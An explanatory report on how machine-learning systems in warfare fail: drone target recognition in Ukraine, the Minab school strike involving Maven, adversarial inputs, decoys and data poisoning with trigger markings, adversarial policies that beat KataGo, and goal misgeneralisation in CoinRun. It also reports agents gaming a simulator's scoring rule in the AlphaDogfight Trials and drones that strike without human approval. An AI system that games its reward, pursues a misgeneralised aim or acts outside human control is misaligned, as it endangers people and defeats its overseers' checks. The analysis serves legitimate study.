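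Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's 13th Khartiia Brigade, told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that trees can confuse the algorithms and that the software sometimes mistakes the metallic glint of a puddle for a vehicle. Operators therefore have to double-check the automatic locks. The unit still makes good use of guidance. In one attack CEPA describes, a reconnaissance drone spotted a vehicle, Volkov ordered a strike, and the attacking drone kept its lock despite an unreliable radio link.

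Reported recognition ranges differ widely. Stepanenko's manufacturer said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. Differences between cameras may explain much of the gap. Suppose a cheap camera spreads a 120-degree view over 720 pixels, or 6 pixels per degree. At 500 metres, a vehicle 3 metres wide covers about a third of a degree, or 2 pixels. No training data could make a vehicle recognisable from 2 pixels, but a camera with a narrower view or more pixels would show far more detail.

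The most recent account, a Ukrainian-language report for Radio Svoboda by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), is also among the most enthusiastic. It quotes a remark that the AI spots a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it when a person may not even see it. This suggests that recognition can now help operators at a useful distance. But the remark describes the software when it works, and a detector that finds some targets its operator would miss may still miss many others.

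Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones to detect aircraft and classifies them by sound instead of by image. CSIS reports a false positive rate of 1.6% and detection ranges of 4.8 km for drones and 6.9 km for cruise missiles. The task is narrower than searching a treeline for targets, since the system has to separate a few kinds of engine from other sounds such as cars and birds. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain the model.

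CSIS also describes a case of distribution shift. Early in the 2022 invasion, a volunteer team that later became part of Ukraine's defence ministry trained models on footage from fixed cameras along major roads, where Russian columns were passing. The models could identify the equipment and help analysts track it. After Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads, the footage and the models trained on it became less useful. The team turned to drone video, in which vehicles appeared at different angles, sizes and resolutions.

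The problem arose because the front had moved, not because the original models were faulty. In response, the team trained several small models, each for a particular kind of footage, and found them much more accurate than a single general one. It also built a separate test set that included tanks in different colours, under anti-drone nets and hidden in bushes.

The table lists the main Ukrainian figures and where they come from.

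| Figure | What it describes | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Success up from 10–20% to 70–80% | Drone strikes with autonomous navigation | Study based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, reported by CSIS |
| Four times likelier to hit | Guidance after a person selects the target | The Fourth Law, which makes the module |
| Less than half of targets | Automatic targeting | Aero Center, which makes and operates drones |
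| No recognition at 500 metres | FPV cameras | Unnamed Ukrainian manufacturer, cited by Stepanenko |
| Success of 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for very skilled pilots | Strikes with small, cheap FPV drones | Front-line operators, interviewed by CSIS |

No independent body has published a trial that establishes which of these figures are correct. Operators, unlike manufacturers, have no product to sell, but their figures are also estimates.

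These systems were also a small part of the war for most of the period the reports cover. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Stepanenko concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale by June 2025. Both were turning to drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed and need no recognition software.

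Ukrainian companies that spoke to Air Force Times said they always left the final strike decision to an operator. Some Russian drones may not. Stepanenko cites a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert's report of a Russian drone, flown in groups of two to six, that finds and selects its own targets and strikes without human approval. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in tests in May 2025. If the report is right, these drones perform the harder task of finding and selecting targets with nobody to notice when they mistake a puddle or a civilian truck for one. No figures for their errors are public.

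### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two US cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more.

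People suspected AI because the United States had used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven does much more than the image recognition that the 60% figure describes. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that it combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, then proposed which unit should attack a target and with what weapons. A wrong target could therefore enter such a system even if no model misread an image.

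Press reports suggest this is what happened. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016, and the school also had its own website.

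According to ifeng's Chinese-language summary of the Pentagon inquiry (2026), which draws on US press reports from September, commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the site. US intelligence analysts recorded these changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account, from three sources, that officials were also warned repeatedly before the strike to re-verify outdated intelligence in general.

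A stale target record and a model's misclassification are different failures that need different remedies. A model misclassifies a target when it receives a current image of a school and labels it a barracks. Better training data or a better camera might prevent that. A record is stale when it still lists a barracks at a set of coordinates years after the building became a school. Even a perfect recognition model cannot correct the record without a current image of the building.

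For software that relies only on the record, this resembles concept shift, because the coordinates and the entry stay the same while the correct answer changes from military to civilian. But newer images showed the change. The remedy would have been to update the record or compare it with a recent image before the strike.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials who blamed the strike on the people who compile target lists. The base was probably on a US list built up over decades. Human reviewers normally check such targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. The officials did not know whether anyone had done so in Minab. Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike, since even an internet search would have turned up the school.

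Later reports described a larger role for Maven. EconoTimes summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. It found that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among its recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. This doesn't contradict Albergotti's sources, because people could have put the site on the list years earlier and Maven could have picked it from there.

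Some staff had also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to the September reports that ifeng summarises. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, argues that such platforms do include functions that flag the age of data and prompt further checks. On that view, if the system received old data, whoever configured it made a preventable mistake. It is unclear whether Central Command's version had such a check switched on or staff merely assumed it did.

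Speed may have made outdated records, an old source of error, more dangerous. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. The campaign reached 13,000 targets within a month. If one record in 1,000 were out of date in a way that mattered, a campaign of that size would hit 13 wrong sites. A slower process would use the same records but leave more time to check each one. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the Minab site, and it linked their absence to staff cuts.

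The headlines make stronger claims than the evidence supports. Albergotti's blames humans, not AI, while IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) is nearly the opposite, although the article's summary also lists outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff. The Pentagon had released no findings when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the case on 26 November in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

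Without those findings, nobody outside the inquiry can say whether a learned model selected the school's coordinates or a simpler search retrieved them from a database. It is also unclear whether any image-recognition software examined a current picture of the site. Reports differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven. Air Force Times says it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes, while Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents. Neither account establishes what, if anything, Claude produced about the school.

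## What does an enemy add that weather and terrain do not?

An enemy can search for a model's errors and then arrange for them to happen every time. Weather and terrain cause errors by chance, as when puddles in Ukrainian fields confuse drones, so those errors occur about as often as the conditions that produce them.

### Average and worst-case error

An ordinary test measures average error. Let err(x) be 1 if the model gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let E stand for the average over the test distribution. Then

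average error = E[ err(x) ].

An enemy can change the input before the model receives it. Let A(x) be the set of inputs that the enemy can turn x into, including x itself, while the correct answer stays the same. For a tank, A(x) might include images of the same tank under a net, behind a hedge or with a cold engine. The enemy picks whichever works best, so

worst-case error = E[ max of err(x′) over all x′ in A(x) ].

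If the enemy can change nothing, the two errors are equal. Otherwise the error after the enemy adapts can be far higher than the error in testing. Suppose a detector misses 1% of tanks in testing, and these are all the tanks under one kind of net. An enemy who discovers this can cover all its tanks with such nets. The detector will then miss every tank, though it would still miss only 1% of those in the old test images.

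To exploit a model's weakness, an enemy has to find it and be able to trigger it repeatedly. It could not reproduce misses caused by random noise in the sensor. But when an army installs the same model in thousands of drones, a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest, whereas human lookouts don't all make the same mistakes.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared deliberate and random disruption, mostly using programs that had learned simplified poker by playing against themselves. During play, some of a program's options disappeared, either at random or because an adversary removed them. The adversary's removals were 2.2 times as effective as random ones in a game with 50 possible states and 4.8 times as effective in one with 5,531. Further training did not help the programs recover.

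### Adversarial inputs, decoys and poisoned data

Even a small alteration can turn an ordinary image into an adversarial input. Suppose a linear classifier scores an image by taking a weighted sum of the brightness of its 10,000 pixels, which ranges from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. If noise moves each pixel randomly up or down by 0.01, the changes mostly cancel out, so the score typically moves by about 0.02. If someone chooses the directions so that every change pushes the score the same way, it moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. That can lower the model's confidence that a vehicle is military from 73% to 27%, although a person would hardly notice the difference in the image. Deep networks are more complicated, but small deliberate changes fool them too.

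An enemy in the field usually has to change the scene a drone sees, because it cannot edit the pixels in the drone's computer. The change has to work at different distances and from angles the enemy cannot choose. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on radar target recognition. Four virtual metal reflectors on and around a vehicle fooled a standard classifier 69.1% of the time, even though the attacker did not know the radar's viewing angle. Earlier simulations had assumed the attacker knew it.

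The figure still comes from a simulation that favoured the attacker, who had full access to the classifier. Lemeire and colleagues also reviewed earlier work and found that nobody had physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a radar recognition system. It is therefore unknown how close an attack on real ground, with a real aircraft overhead, would come to 69.1%. Radar does help a deceiver in one way, because people find its images hard to read. An army therefore relies more on software to interpret them, and the disguise doesn't have to look natural to a human.

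Camouflage and decoys are much older than machine learning and require no access to a model. Camouflage causes misses, and Ukrainian drone makers already blame it for many of their drones' misses. A model that uses shortcuts may also be fooled by disguises that would not fool a person. The accuracy of Shaya's radar classifier collapsed on new kinds of ground, so parking a tank somewhere unusual might hide it from such a model but not from an analyst.

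Decoys cause false alarms. Suppose an area contains 20 tanks and 60 decoys, and a detector flags 90% of the tanks and half the decoys. It raises 48 alarms, of which 18 (37.5%) are correct. An army that fires one weapon at each flagged object uses 30 on decoys.

An enemy can also poison the training data. It might slip in examples with wrong labels, or examples that teach the model to give a chosen answer whenever a certain marking appears. If the test images come from the same poisoned collection, a good test score does not show that the model is sound. A US National Academies report on testing Air Force AI therefore lists the integrity of the data, the model and its output among the things to protect. Protecting the data is harder in war, because an army that retrains on fresh battlefield images is using scenes that the enemy helped to arrange. If an analyst mistakenly labels a decoy as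 a tank, the next version of the model will learn to recognise decoys as tanks.

### When the enemy responds to the model

Once a model is in use, people change their behaviour because of it. *Strategic classification*, a theory Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, describes how people do this to get a favourable decision. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) gives the example of loan applicants who take out extra credit cards to raise their credit scores without becoming any more likely to repay.

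*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) models the problem as a game. The learner first chooses a classifier f. Each agent then sees f and may change its features from x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). It picks the x′ that maximises the benefit of the resulting classification minus the cost, and keeps x if no change is worth its cost.

Suppose an army's detector flags any vehicle with a heat reading of 50 or more, and suppose every military vehicle reads at least 50 and every civilian one reads less. A military crew can lower its vehicle's reading by 1 with an hour's work, and will work up to 10 hours to avoid being flagged. Crews whose vehicles read from 50 to 59 will lower their readings to 49, and the detector will miss all of these vehicles.

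The army can respond by lowering the threshold to 40. A crew starting at 50 would now need 11 hours of work, so it doesn't bother, and the detector catches every military vehicle again. In the standard theory this solves the problem, because everyone knows the rule and wants to avoid the flag, so civilians whose vehicles read between 40 and 49 would also spend up to 10 hours on them and escape it. But in a war, civilians don't know the threshold and have no reason to think about their heat reading, so the change that defeats the enemy's disguise would also cause the detector to flag civilians in that range.

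*Performative prediction* is a more general theory, which covers any case in which deploying a model changes the data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when the model with parameters θ is in use. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if

θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all θ,

where the risk is the model's average loss, such as its error rate. In other words, if the army deploys θ*, waits for the enemy to respond and retrains on the new data, it gets θ* back. Without stability, retraining turns into what *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a "cat-and-mouse game".

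The heat detector shows how such a game can go on forever. With the threshold at 40, crews have stopped disguising their vehicles. New data will therefore show military vehicles at 50 or above and civilian vehicles below 50, which makes 50 the best threshold for those data. If the army goes back to 50, crews will disguise their vehicles again. Retraining on the latest data fails here because those data show how the enemy behaved under the previous threshold.

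An equilibrium between model and enemy would end the cycle but could still be bad for the army. If the enemy has a disguise that defeats every available sensor, a model that misses most tanks can be stable because no other model would do better on the same data. A later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers, since the data a stable model brings about never give reason to replace it. The *performatively optimal* model instead minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), which accounts for how the enemy would respond to each possible model, but finding it requires knowing those responses in advance.

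Recent work has made stability easier to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proved that a broad class of learning methods converges to it however the data respond to the model. These methods update as data arrive, and their average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for a stable mixture, in which the learner picks each model it deploys at random from a set. It also tries to limit the number of deployments, because deploying a new model often takes far more resources than collecting data. That is surely true of an army, which would have to test every new version and install it on equipment at the front.

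These results assume that D is fixed, so the same model always draws the same response. A real enemy acquires new equipment and learns from its mistakes, so it may respond differently the second time.

### Go programs that lost to weak players

In games, researchers can measure how far a player is from equilibrium. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines *exploitability* as the amount each player could gain by switching to the best reply, averaged over the players. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by switching. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each is slightly exploitable, because an opponent who always plays paper wins 40 rounds in 100 and loses 30.

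The board game Go is too big for anyone to calculate a program's exploitability exactly, but training an opponent to beat the program gives a lower bound. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this to KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained their own program only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run this copy on any position but could not read its parameters.

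The researchers' first opponent program tricked KataGo into ending the game early, and adding a simple rule blocked this attack completely. They then trained a second opponent against the repaired program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected its mistake only one move before the capture.

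At 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, KataGo is far stronger than any human player, but the second opponent won 97% of games against it. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on expensive home computers, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the opponent plays so badly that human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned its strategy from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

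*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new opponents against each. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had begun starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. Tseng's team created the other two. For the second, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and for the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. In the table, every opponent of a defended program had trained further against that program or a closely related one.

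| Program | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such practice | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, more such practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
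| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR AI, where several of the attackers worked.

The defences worked well against the attacks they were built to stop. The original opponent won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version at just 32 visits. But each time, a new variant of the ring trick worked, even though human players find all the variants about equally easy to handle. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings rather than rings in general. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. An opponent using this trick won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

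The vision transformer also lost, which rules out the usual network design as the cause. Tseng's team suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore the situations in which it is weak. KataGo plays superbly in the positions that arise in normal games, so the opponent creates a distribution shift by steering the game towards other positions.

More recent studies of other games had similar results. In the two-player fighting game described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training against a varied population of opponents usually made programs harder to exploit. But a program trained to exploit them eventually beat every one more than half the time, and human players could win fairly consistently with well-timed low kicks. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) describes card-playing agents that were closely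 matched against each other but differed by 28 percentage points against an opponent trained to beat them. That figure is based on only one training run per agent, but it suggests that a contest between two systems may be a poor guide to which would do better against a determined enemy.

Go is in some ways an easy case for the defender, because the rules are fixed, there are few legal moves and the program far outplays any human. But the attackers could practise without limit against an exact copy of the program, which an enemy in war usually cannot do. Training the second opponent took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. An enemy without a copy would have to experiment on real drones, unless it captured one intact and got its model running.

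### Malware detectors and later data

Cyber defence has the longest record of people trying to defeat learned systems. A detector learns from known malicious and harmless programs, and malware writers then change their code to avoid it. Studies that mix old and new programs in training and testing hide the effect of these changes, because the detector learns from examples it could not have had at the time. *TESSERACT* (2024) examined published detectors on 259,230 Android apps from five years. It found biases in earlier studies and showed that periodic tuning can improve performance considerably.

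In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps and trained malware detectors on those from 2013 and 2014. On held-out apps from the same two years, the best detector missed 1.7% of the malware. It missed 50.5% of the malware from 2016–2017 and 64.1% from 2018–2025, though the results varied a lot from year to year. Over the same periods, the share of harmless apps it wrongly flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so a security team that only heard about false alarms would have thought the detector was improving.

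Some of this loss may not be due to attackers. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless apps had changed even more than malware since 2013, probably because Android and the tools for writing apps had changed. Malware authors use the same tools, so some of the changes in malware had nothing to do with evading detection. No study here separates the effect of these changes from that of deliberate evasion. The errors Haque's team measured were overwhelmingly missed malware, which fits deliberate evasion but doesn't prove it.

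The harm from drift and the harm from deliberate attack can also add up. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested malware detectors on Android apps from 2008 to 2020. As the gap between training and test years grew, accuracy fell on both ordinary apps and deliberately altered ones. Retraining on all the data up to that point helped but did not restore the original robustness. The researchers altered the numerical descriptions of apps rather than the apps themselves, so some of the altered versions might not work as real malware.

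Regular updates help malware detectors a great deal. Kamol's team measured detectors by F1, a score out of 100 that is high only when a detector finds most of the malware and raises few false alarms. Detectors that used apps' code and declared permissions, and were trained only once, on apps from 2013, scored at most 36 on apps from 2018–2025. A method that received 400 newly labelled apps every month scored 71.

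Those labels take human work. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps reach Google's store each day, while an average company can review 80 by hand. Reliable labels would be even harder for an army to get, because someone has to establish what was really under the net. To estimate how long an intrusion or malware detector will stay useful, Steier and colleagues recommend dividing the dataset into segments and measuring how quickly the data loses its value. They also suggest the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of data by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Both checks show how fast conditions have changed so far, but an enemy who has just worked out how a detector operates may change much faster.

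### What deception costs the enemy

Deception takes effort, which limits how much damage an enemy can do with it. Strategic classification assumes that agents change their features only when the benefit outweighs the effort. Nets, decoys and reflectors cost money and take time, and a crew hiding its tank isn't using it to fight. An army's model therefore doesn't have to be impossible to fool, as long as fooling it takes more resources than the result is worth to the enemy.

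The Go experiments give this argument some support. Over the nine rounds of attack and defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. A fresh opponent that had never played the earlier versions won 81% of games against the final program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Using several different models may also help. Without being retrained, an attacker using the ring trick won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs, though people have since used the trick by hand to beat both. An army with a variety of models might therefore keep one trick from defeating all its drones at once, at least until the enemy adapted.

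A detector hardened to ignore patterns that an enemy could fake also loses patterns that were useful. CSET warns that an antivirus system hardened in this way may become worse at recognising new malware.

Combining sensors also makes deception harder, because a net that hides a tank from a camera may do little against radar or a heat sensor. How much it helps depends on how the army combines them. Suppose each of two sensors misses a disguised tank 70% of the time, mistakes a decoy for a real tank 70% of the time, and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary civilian vehicles. If the sensors err independently, the results are as follows.

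| Rule for raising an alarm | Disguised tanks missed | Decoys flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough | 49% | 91% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree | 91% | 49% | 0.25% |

Each rule makes one kind of deception harder and the other easier, so an enemy who learns which rule is in use can switch between nets and decoys to exploit it. Assuming that the sensors fail independently is also optimistic, since a barn can hide a tank from several of them at once.

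Kamol and colleagues tested something similar by combining three views of each app: its code and permissions, its behaviour when run, and the structure of its function calls. The best combination raised one detector's F1 from 36 to 48 on apps from 2018–2025, but did not improve it on apps from 2016–2017. The three views agreed less and less over time, and by 2024 they agreed less often than chance would predict.

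## Why do errors grow when a learned system chooses actions?

If a drone that chooses its own route turns the wrong way, its camera's next picture shows a place where it should not be, which may look like nothing in its training data. The drone is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further off course. It causes its own distribution shift, even if the terrain, weather and enemy are exactly as they were in training. A malware detector's errors do not build up in this way, because missing one app has no effect on which app comes next.

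### How one mistake leads to others

A policy is the learned rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The simplest way to train one is by imitation, in which a skilled pilot flies many missions and engineers train a model to predict the pilot's action in each situation. Let e be the share of those situations in which the model picks a different action from the pilot. An ordinary test on held-out flights measures e.

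Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much harm such errors can do over a mission of T steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) built on that result. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0, if all goes well, and 1, if it goes as badly as possible. If an error affected only its own step, the policy's expected total penalty would exceed the pilot's by at most eT.

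But an error can also take the policy into situations the pilot never met, where e does not measure how often it will err. In the worst case, it gets every later step wrong. The chances of an error at each of the T steps add up to eT, so the chance that the policy has left the pilot's course by any given step is at most eT. Once it has left, each step adds at most 1 to the extra cost. Over T steps, the extra cost can therefore reach T × eT = eT².

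With e = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. Doubling the mission's length quadruples the first figure but only doubles the second.

The extra cost reaches 10 only if all the errors come at the first step, where the policy then has a 10% chance of ruining the whole mission. If it is equally likely to err at every step and never recovers, the extra cost is about 4.9. Most real mistakes do less harm because a good pilot can correct them. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the pilot takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost is at most ueT, provided that e is the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into. If the pilot can always recover within five steps, u is at most about 5 and the limit falls from 10 to 0.5.

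To get a low error rate in those situations, engineers need training examples from them. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects these examples in rounds. The engineers first train a policy on the pilot's own flights, then let the policy fly while the pilot marks the right action for each situation it reaches. They add these corrections to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. In tests on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

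Corrections do not help when a mistake cannot be undone. If a drone hits a tree early in its mission, even the best pilot cannot recover, so u is close to T and the limit is again close to eT². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) found that in the worst case, methods that ask an expert for corrections cannot improve on plain imitation. The corrections also cover only the places where the policy ran during training.

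### Skilful pursuit of the wrong aim

Many systems that choose actions learn by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The system, usually called an agent, tries out actions, often in a simulator, and training makes the actions that lead to a higher score more likely. Because the agent practises in situations that its own actions produce, it avoids the mismatch behind the eT² result, at least while conditions stay the same. When conditions change, it can fail in another way, called goal misgeneralisation, in which it keeps its skill but pursues the wrong aim. "Aim" here means a pattern of behaviour, not a desire.

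In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, the shortcut of going right had always earned the same reward as getting the coin.

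Langosco's team let the character pass through the end wall to find out what the agent was heading for. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so it was not aiming for the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an engineer who used the critic to predict the agent's behaviour would have been wrong.

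In another test, the team trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered, and the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

Suppose engineers train a drone in a simulator where enemy missile launchers always stand at the end of a dirt track. In a new country, the drone might skilfully follow a track to a farmhouse. A drone that had lost its flying skill would probably crash in a field. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, since a capable agent can use its skills to do much more harm. It may also be harder to spot, because an operator would see the drone flying well.

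In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that when coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels, the agent learned to find them anywhere. Agents in mazes needed more varied training. Langosco's team trained them to find cheese somewhere in a region around one corner, and the agents continued to rely on location until that region was quite large.

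*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin even though the coin was on the right in every level that rewarded it. The agent kept learning in the new levels, without any information about rewards there. An army could use this method only if it had access to the new conditions. A simpler remedy is to break the coincidence during training. Langosco's team knew which coincidence to break because they had created it, but an army's engineers would first have to notice that all their simulated launchers stand at the end of tracks.

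### Dogfights in a simulator

Air combat is the best-documented military case of learned policies moving from simulation to reality. In 2019 and 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams built programs to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one gun battles. In the final, an agent from the company Heron Systems won 5–0 against a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. The organisers' account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), attributes the win to the agent's very accurate shooting as the aircraft first met.

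The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's agent flew straight at its opponents while firing and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, human pilots normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart and may not attack head-on. These rules prevent accidents, but they are also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

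The scoring rule helps explain these tactics. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule in its account of Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second and also beat the human pilot 5–0. An agent damaged its opponent, without firing simulated bullets, whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of the agent's nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − d) / 2,500, which is 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. An agent therefore gained by pointing its nose precisely at the enemy at close range from any direction, and the formula had no term for debris.

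The AlphaDogfight agents scored very well, but the score left out something that matters to a pilot. More tests in the same simulator would not have revealed the omission, because they would have used the same score. This problem differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which, as Langosco and colleagues point out, the agent scores badly in the new setting.

The simulator also gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues call this perfect information unrealistic. The organisers designed the pilot's virtual-reality display to give him matching information, but he had to read it while flying.

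Pope's team also saw tiny errors compound. When they ran the same network with the same inputs on a different type of graphics processor, its outputs differed by about 0.000001. The agent acted 50 times per simulated second, so a five-minute fight could involve 15,000 actions, each slightly changing the situation for the next. The differences sometimes grew large enough to reverse the result of a fight. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and trained the agent on truncated numbers to keep its behaviour consistent. Even if an agent's win rate stayed the same on a new processor, rehearsing a particular fight on different hardware could not show how that fight would end.

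### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA and the Air Force then moved learned agents to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries safety pilots who can switch the AI off. After the first AI flights in December 2022, DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". In September 2023, the aircraft flew its first dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

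By then, the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. Officials quoted in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) said that gaps remained between simulated and real tests and that the agents had behaved in some unexpected ways. The officials withheld the win–loss record, citing national security.

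The real fights were more cautious than the simulated ones. Testers started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet. On a May 2024 flight with the Air Force Secretary on board, they came within 1,000 feet of each other, as Copp (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*. Copp wrote that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots, but gave no figures. The school's chief test pilot told Copp that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". Engineers fed data from each flight back into the simulator for further training.

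The flights show that an agent trained in simulation can fly a real fighter safely under close supervision, with frequent changes to its software. They are much weaker evidence about combat, because the agents still did not have to find their opponent. Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the X-62A's agent received the other aircraft's data directly instead of working it out from sensors. He adds that the flights did not include a contested environment or an uncooperative adversary. In combat, warning receivers report threats that are not there, and infrared cameras lose aircraft against a low-contrast sky. An aircraft that loses GPS has to estimate its position from its own movements, and that estimate can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more.

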